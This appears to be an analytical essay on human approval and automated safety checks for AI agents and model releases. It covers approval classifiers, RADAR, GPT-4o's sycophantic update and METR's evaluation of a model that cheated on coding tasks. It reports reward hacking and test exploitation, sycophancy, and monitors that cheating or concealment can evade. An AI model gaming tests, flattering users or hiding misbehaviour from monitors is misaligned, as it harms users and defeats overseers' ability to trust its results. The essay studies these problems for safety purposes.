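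Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But even early on, testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions favoured the check in some ways. The testers had no code of their own to lose. The experiment also involved only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure false alarms. Programmers working on their own projects might do better. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action, which suggests that they do pay attention to some questions. (Of course, many people probably reject a plan because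 they want something different and not because it is dangerous.)

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and all of the sessions had raised an alarm in Anthropic's safety systems. The two groups may have differed in the kind of work they did or in what had triggered the alarm.

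### Why the miss rates differ so much

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a far worse result from an independent test. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The computer also held jobs that belonged to other people or other tickets, and an action counted as dangerous if it affected any of them. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81% (95% confidence interval about 74% to 87%).

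The table sets this beside Anthropic's own figures.

| Dangerous cases | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which Claude went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier examined | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |

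Anthropic changed the classifier between March and August, so the rows don't all describe the same version. With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could easily be 10% or 30%. The order of the rows still makes sense, because the check does well when an action would be wrong in almost any project and badly when the same action would be fine on a similar job.

Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never saw. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically. Many of these occurred when Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data and edited the file that listed the data instead. Claude was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. Probably few real projects keep a system's live state in a file like this, so the test may overstate how often edits cause such harm.

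Leaving out the edits lowers the miss rate only to 70%, so the ambiguity of the requests matters more than the edits do. Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it examined, a false alarm rate of 32%, compared with 0.4% in ordinary use. Another model produced the labels, but a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44.

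Anthropic's explanation for its classifier's misses fits this pattern. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

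This suggests that a person who approves an action both judges whether it is dangerous and gives permission for it. A check can take over the judgement, and on clear cases it seems to do so better than an inattentive person. But it can't give permission on the user's behalf. It can only look for permission the user has already given, and sometimes the conversation doesn't show whether the user gave it. Permission was easier to check for the refunds in AuthorizationPairs, because each scenario included a record of who had authorised what.

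A better classifier would therefore be of limited help. When an action is clearly dangerous but it isn't clear whether the user has permitted it, the agent should probably ask a specific question, such as whether to delete the branches on the shared server as well. The user can answer that much more easily than a request to approve a long command.

Security testers have also found attacks that get past each company's check, and both companies accept that some risk remains.

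### When the request doesn't show the danger

Neither a person nor a check can judge an action properly if the important facts are missing from the request. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a command commonly used to delete old build files and recompile a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same request may remove only the old build files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another.

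Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It then gives a model a short report of what happened, including which files changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to connect to anything. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the project and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

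| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A model that blocked many commands could prevent most of this harm, but it also blocked most of the harmless commands. Predicting the commands' effects prevented more harm but did not reduce the false alarms. The model could distinguish dangerous tasks from harmless ones only when it was given the commands' actual effects.

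A weaker model given the same report blocked far fewer safe twins than before, but its rate of harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so good evidence doesn't make up for poor judgement. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. However, Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the classifier, so they didn't test the product as Anthropic ships it.

Caper works only if the trial run is harmless and typical. It can't undo a message that has left the computer, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network. A tool could also behave well during the trial and cause damage later, and none of their tasks tested for this.

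### Where should the person come in?

A person working with a check can approve every action, decide only the cases the check flags, audit a sample afterwards, or veto actions that would otherwise go ahead. We can compare these arrangements using the previous section's example, in which 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous and the check flags 90 of them, along with 400 acceptable ones. A careful person catches 90% of the dangerous actions she reads, and an inattentive one catches 14%, about the same as Anthropic's testers.

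| Design | Actions the person reads | Dangerous actions carried out (careful person) | Dangerous actions carried out (inattentive person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything, no check | 100,000 | 10 | 86 |
| Check blocks what it flags, no person | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Person decides what the check flags | 490 | 19 | 87 |
| Check blocks what it flags, person reads the rest | 99,510 | 1 | 9 |

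(The bottom row assumes that the person's errors are independent of the check's. With the overlap in Anthropic's study, an inattentive person would hardly catch any of the remaining ten.)

Passing flagged actions to an inattentive person is little better than having no check, because she approves most of them. Most flags are false alarms, which could easily make her inattentive. Auto mode avoids this problem by letting the check's decision stand and having the agent try something else. Asking the user about every action that auto mode's filter flags but its reasoning step clears would probably help little too. It would add about 810 questions per 10,000 actions. In Anthropic's 52 cases, about five dangerous actions fell into this group, and a user as inattentive as the testers would probably have stopped at most one.

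But the table may understate how well escalation works. A person who reads 490 requests will be less tired than one who reads 100,000, and each flagged request comes with a warning and a reason. Anthropic's testers saw their dangerous command among ordinary requests, without a warning. Escalation also saves useful work, because the person can approve safe requests that the check flagged by mistake. It makes the most sense when the person has information that the check lacks, such as what she meant by "clean up".

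Audits are better for measuring how well a check works than for preventing harm. If someone read a random 1,000 of the 99,510 actions that the check passed, they would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten misses. An auditor would find more misses by reading the actions that the check nearly blocked. In auto mode, the actions that the filter flags and the reasoning step clears make up about 8% of ordinary traffic, but they accounted for about 60% of the misses in the 52 cases. Based on that small sample, an auditor would find a miss among these actions about seven times as often as among actions chosen at random.

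A veto works only if someone looks in time and the action can be reversed. Wu and colleagues tested a related design, YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them before a person reviews the result. Just over a third of the hidden-tool tasks ended in harm, including 33 of the 36 runs in which the agent undid nothing. On another set of 682 tasks, YoloFS did no better than having no approval at all (21.2% harmful compared with 19.7%). Some of those tasks involved leaking passwords or other data, which cannot be undone.

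Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". This advice is sensible only if the reviewer is careful. On the table's figures, a careful person who reads everything the check passes reduces the misses from ten to one, while an inattentive one may only add delay.

### Code changes at Meta

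Meta has combined several of these designs in RADAR, which reviews changes to the company's code. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that changes more than doubled in size within a year, and that each developer produced 51% more of them. They attribute most of this growth to AI agents. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

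How RADAR treats a change depends on where it came from:

- Some changes come from fixed transformations, such as reorganising the list of libraries at the top of every file. People approve the transformation once, and the individual changes then need no AI review.
- A change written by AI has to satisfy fixed rules, get a low enough score from a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and pass a review by a language model that is at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. The change then waits for a set time in which a person can still reject it.
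- A change written by a person goes through similar checks, but by default only the 5% with the lowest predicted risk qualify. The author can then merge the change immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

Any code change that fails RADAR's checks goes to a human reviewer. Some code always needs human review, including code that falls under US financial reporting rules. RADAR accepts changes made with Meta's main AI coding tool only if the set of instructions used also has a record of no incidents and few reversals over the previous 60 days. A daily limit applies to how many of these changes can skip human review.

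RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes one-third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they would probably have done well under any kind of review.

Meta's risk score shows how large this effect can be. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (60/10), and the rest at 0.44 times the average rate (40/90). Sorting the changes would alone produce this more than 13-fold difference, even if reviewers found no faults.

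A fairer test would take changes that qualify for RADAR and randomly send half of them to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. They say that experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them. That is relevant, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong and worked for the company that built RADAR.

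We also can't tell from the published figures how far Meta can safely go. The company relaxed one threshold so that the safest 50% of changes qualified instead of the safest 25%, and Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable. But they report the rates of reversals and incidents only for all the changes together, not before and after. A rise among the newly eligible changes could be hidden in the total. (They also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, because a cut of 100% would already bring it to zero.)

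Adams and colleagues point out that reviewers learn how a system works by reading each other's changes, so automated approval has a drawback that a miss rate would not measure. They think the trade-off is currently favourable because RADAR handles unusually simple changes, but that this could shift as RADAR takes on more. If it did, the people who receive the difficult cases would know less about the code than reviewers do now.

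### Automation bias and the law

Approval fatigue comes from too many requests, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, can affect someone who sees only a few. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied people doing a simulated flying task, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. People with the computer missed events it didn't flag, and sometimes followed its recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring part of the task.

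This matters for every design in which a person reviews an action after a check has passed it. Anthropic's testers judged the commands without seeing auto mode's verdict. They caught 6 of the 116 it missed, and might have caught even fewer if they had known that auto mode had approved them. A reviewer at Meta who looks at a change after RADAR has let it through is in a similar position to a tester who knows the verdict. One precaution is to have people record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, as engineers can do when a model suggests defeaters for a safety case.

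Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But two inattentive people can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 14% of the errors, together they would catch about 26%.

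These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act.

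Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could therefore comply with a design closer to RADAR's than to Claude Code's manual mode. It would still have to show that the oversight was effective, and a record of thousands of approvals wouldn't be enough. Planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the overseers stop, as Anthropic did with its testers, would be much better evidence.

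## What do checks miss when every one of them passes?

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By Monday it was withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

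The update had passed every check that could have blocked it. Some people who tried it beforehand thought something was wrong, but they had only an impression as evidence, and the scores were good.

### How OpenAI approved the update

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers to prompts and rates each answer with several reward signals. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

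Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH won.

| Review | What it examined | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
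| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects like suicide and health | among the best candidates |
| A/B test | thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | how the model feels to talk to | "felt" slightly off to some testers |

None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before one release measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022.

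OpenAI therefore had to choose between the scores and the testers' judgement. It released HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. The difference matters because the testers had a vague feeling in OpenAI's account, but in the employees' account they had already named the fault and the company gave their opinion too little weight.

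On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The full return to GG, a version from late March, started on Monday and took about 24 hours. GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Another weakness of A/B tests is that they measure the difference between two versions, so they can't detect a fault that both share, and a series of small changes for the worse could pass one at a time.

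OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer one announced changes to the release process:

- problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release;
- testers' impressions can block one too, even when the A/B test looks good;
- the release process will include evaluations for sycophancy;
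- some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.

### What is hard to write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. If safety experts' judgement works the same way, a check built from what they say will miss some of the cues they respond to, and they will sometimes object before they can give a reason. The testers who said that HH felt off fit this prediction well, at least by OpenAI's account.

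*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they did it. The researchers then questioned them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

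So knowledge that nobody has stated may still be possible to state. If OpenAI had asked its testers to correct the conversations that bothered them most, and most of the corrections had removed praise or agreement, the team would have had a name for the problem and the first examples for a test.

A second difficulty is that the wording of a rule doesn't settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates, and someone has to decide by considering the rule's purpose. If Hart is right, a check will be reliable on central cases, its errors will cluster in borderline cases, and adding definitions will change which cases are borderline without eliminating them. Auto mode's misreading of what users had consented to is an error of this kind.

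The boundaries of "supportive" are also unsettled. Telling a grieving person that she did all she could may be kind, but telling someone with a hopeless business plan that it's brilliant may cost him his savings. An evaluation that rewarded supportive answers could easily pass both. OpenAI observed that qualities like being useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

Safety researchers also distinguish between the written procedure for a job and how people actually do it. Hospital and factory staff adapt the official procedure to missing equipment, interruptions and unusual cases. A check based on the procedure will therefore flag some sensible adaptations as violations and miss dangers in the parts of the job that the procedure leaves out.

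OpenAI says expert testing is meant to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss, but when testers disagreed with the scores for the GPT-4o release, OpenAI went with the scores. Many people had also started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI admits hadn't been a primary focus. The safety evaluations were mostly designed around a malicious user trying to get something dangerous out of the model. They were much less suited to detecting when the model harmed a lonely user by agreeing with him.

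### The evidence for trusting formulas

A strong counterargument is that experts' unstated knowledge is often worth less than they think. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or reoffending. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians but predicted better in almost every study.

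Lewis Goldberg took this further in 1970 by making formulas out of the experts themselves. He gave 29 clinicians the personality test profiles of patients and asked whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Each profile had 11 scores, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>11</sub>. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out the weights that best reproduced that clinician's verdicts:

*M* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>11</sub>*x*<sub>11</sub>

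These weights came from the clinician's opinions, not the patients' true diagnoses, so the formula was only a crude copy of the clinician's judgement. Yet *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A clinician may judge the same profile differently on Monday and on Friday, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. Some algebra makes the argument more precise. Let *J* be the judge's verdicts, *M* the formula's copy of them, *T* the truth and *E* whatever part of the verdicts the copy fails to reproduce. Let *r* stand for the correlation between two of these, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. If *R* is the correlation between the judge and the copy, then

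*r*(*J*, *T*) = *R* × *r*(*M*, *T*) + √(1 − *R*²) × *r*(*E*, *T*)

Suppose *R* is 0.8 and the copy's correlation with the truth is 0.5. If *E* is pure noise, the last term is zero and the judge's correlation with the truth is 0.4. The judge does better than the copy only if *E*'s correlation with the truth is more than about 0.17.

*E* would contain Polanyi's unstated knowledge, mixed with the effects of tiredness, moods and irrelevant impressions. Both sides can therefore agree that experts respond to things no formula contains, but they disagree about how much of that response is knowledge. In Goldberg's study, the noise outweighed the knowledge for nearly everyone.

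Dawes found that the weights often hardly matter. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that the same students later received from their teachers. A fitted formula based on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Simply giving all three equal weight reached 0.48. (The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, compared with 111 for the formulas, so its exact value means little.)

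Dawes knew of one published case in which formulas that copied experts did worse on average than the experts themselves. Forty-three loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while the formulas that copied them were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg corrected for the very uneven distribution of some of the financial figures, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied.

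Later reviews found a similar but less dramatic pattern. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and called mechanical methods "almost invariably equal to or superior". *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in most studies they had no substantial advantage. But a formula that only equals an expert is still much cheaper and can check every case.

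### What the experts are for

Experts are still needed. Dawes thought that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, recorded features of each biopsy, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

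This supports building checks in which experts decide which features matter, and perhaps judge each one, while a machine combines the results the same way every time. A rubric works this way. So does a rule that blocks a release if any of several reviewers reports a serious problem. A reviewer still has to notice the problem, but nobody can argue it away when the release decision is made.

The method can't supply a feature that nobody has listed. Meehl's example is known as the broken-leg exception. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, because he goes every week. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Broken legs are rare, so the data behind the formula probably never included one, but the effect is obvious.

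Experts who are free to overrule a formula whenever they like can find a reason to make an exception in almost any case. If accuracy is all that matters, overruling a yes-or-no formula helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases.

Safety decisions are different because the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If delaying a good update costs *D*, releasing a harmful one costs *H* and *p* is the probability that the update is harmful, then delay is the better choice whenever

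*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If a harmful release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, waiting is better whenever the probability of harm is above 1/21, or just under 5%. A tester's bad feeling could therefore be wrong nine times out of ten and still be a good reason to wait. People can easily overlook this if they ask only whether the testers or the scores are more likely to be right.

### When does a feeling deserve attention?

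Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they mostly agreed. Klein admired the intuition of the fire commanders he had studied. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the assessments later proved to have negligible value.

They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not enough, since Kahneman had felt as certain about his candidates as a skilled expert would.

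OpenAI's testers seem to have met these conditions for some judgements but not for others. They talked to each new model at length and knew the Model Spec well, so they had a good chance of noticing a change in the model's manner. They were less able to predict how that change would affect hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, so testers had few chances to learn which of their worries came true. Harm to a user's mental health can also take weeks to appear, and the company may never hear of it. On this view, "it feels off" was a good reason to investigate, but testers' estimates of the resulting harm deserved little trust.

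### What one release can tell us

GPT-4o isn't really a counterexample to Meehl's argument for formulas over expert judgement. Dawes found no study in which experts beat formulas when both had the same codable information, but GPT-4o's testers had noticed something about the model's manner that no evaluation measured. Meehl's formulas also predicted the outcome that people cared about, whereas the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, not whether it was good for them.

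The A/B result also reflected human judgement, since it combined the reactions of ordinary users. A few specialists who knew what the model was supposed to be like disagreed with a larger number of people who were enjoying a conversation.

A single case can refute a general claim, and this one refutes the claim that a model that passes a broad set of good tests must be fit to release. It can't show how often testers are right. For that, we would need to know what they thought of the updates that caused no trouble. Suppose a company makes 100 updates, three of which turn out to be harmful, and its testers dislike two of those three:

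| | Harmless updates the testers also disliked | Share of disliked updates that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning testers | 2 of 97 | 50% |
| Fussy testers | 60 of 97 | 3% |

The fussy testers choose updates no better than chance. But if we hear only about one harmful update that the testers disliked, we can't tell the two groups apart. Companies don't usually publish accounts of releases that went well despite somebody's dislike of them. Also, once people know that something turned out badly, they tend to remember being more worried than they were, and both accounts of HH appeared after the event.

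OpenAI could settle this for its own testers with fairly little effort by having them record a verdict and a reason before every release, then comparing these with what happened afterwards. The comparison would also give the testers the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill.

I think the case best supports a modest version of the argument for judgement. People could have written down the missing criterion, since Anthropic had built a test for it three years earlier. Human testers were useful because they noticed that the criterion was missing.

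### When a system learns to pass

Another problem with HH was that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of the training reward and also among the measures in the A/B test. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people would approve of, so a good test result was to be expected whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering. A longer list of criteria wouldn't have solved this problem.

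People can produce the same effect on purpose. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The laboratory equipment measured the exhaust correctly, but the results didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road. Measurements during real driving exposed the difference.

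Training can teach a model to pass a check with bad answers even if nobody intends it to, whereas Volkswagen's cheating required engineers who meant to deceive the regulator. If a bad answer that passes the check gets the same reward as a good one, training will reinforce whichever kind the model produces more easily.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

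METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, one model it evaluated extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts.

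| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

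Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to hand a week's programming to a model should count it as failure, because the company wouldn't get working software. But a safety assessor wants to know whether the model is dangerously capable. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and scoring the attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is therefore cautious for the company but could lead the assessor to miss a dangerous capability.

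METR still had to reach a conclusion, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls "Critical". It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it. In effect, METR found a problem that its own measurement didn't account for, and relied on judgement instead. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion depends partly on figures from the company that made the model. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, and warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

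We can't tell from these results how much of the cheating came from training. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. Still, it wouldn't be surprising if a model rewarded for passing tests had learned to look for any way to pass them.

### Why acceptance checks should stay out of training

An acceptance check determines whether a system is good enough to use. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 20 of which have the same dangerous flaw, and an acceptance check that misses 10% of flawed models and raises no false alarms. The check flags 18 of the flawed models and passes the other two. The developer could discard the 18 or train them further, using the check as the reward, until they pass. Suppose this training removes the flaw from nine of them and only teaches the other nine not to show it during the check.

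| What the developer does | Models approved | Approved models with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discards the failures | 82 | 2 |
| Trains the failures until they pass | 100 | 11 |
| Trains the failures, then applies a second check that played no part in training | 90 | about 1 |

Training reduced the number of models with the flaw from 20 to 11. But all 11 now pass the first check, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 100% even though the check itself hasn't changed. A developer who still relied on the 10% figure would badly underestimate the danger.

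The bottom row assumes that the second check also misses 10% of flawed models, independently of the first. Independence is an optimistic assumption if the two checks are similar, so the second should work differently, for instance by examining what the model does in real use rather than its answers to a fixed set of questions.

The second check also has to stay separate from the model's development. If the developer trains on its failures, it becomes another version of the first check. Even without such training, a team that keeps adjusting its model until it passes the second check is selecting for models that pass, so a pass gradually becomes weaker evidence of safety. Teams can slow this by replacing the test cases regularly and telling the people who train the model only whether it passed.

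Keeping acceptance checks out of training can waste the best information a developer has. If a rubric like HealthBench captures what doctors want from an answer, training on it should produce better answers, and refusing to do so might leave patients worse off. Developers can train on such a rubric if they use different cases, and preferably different kinds of measurement, for acceptance. OpenAI faces this problem with sycophancy, because it planned both to steer its models away from it in training and to test for it before release. The test will be good evidence only as far as it is independent of the training.

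The same reasoning applies to a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Developers can read this for signs that the model is going to cheat. They could also penalise such signs in training, but the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty might be to cheat without writing about it first. METR therefore considers it good practice that OpenAI doesn't train against the chain of thought.

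GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring picked up incidents that the company then shared. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that worse tendencies would have come to light too. METR could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't distinguish this from a real improvement. METR thinks telling the two apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers don't usually get before a release.
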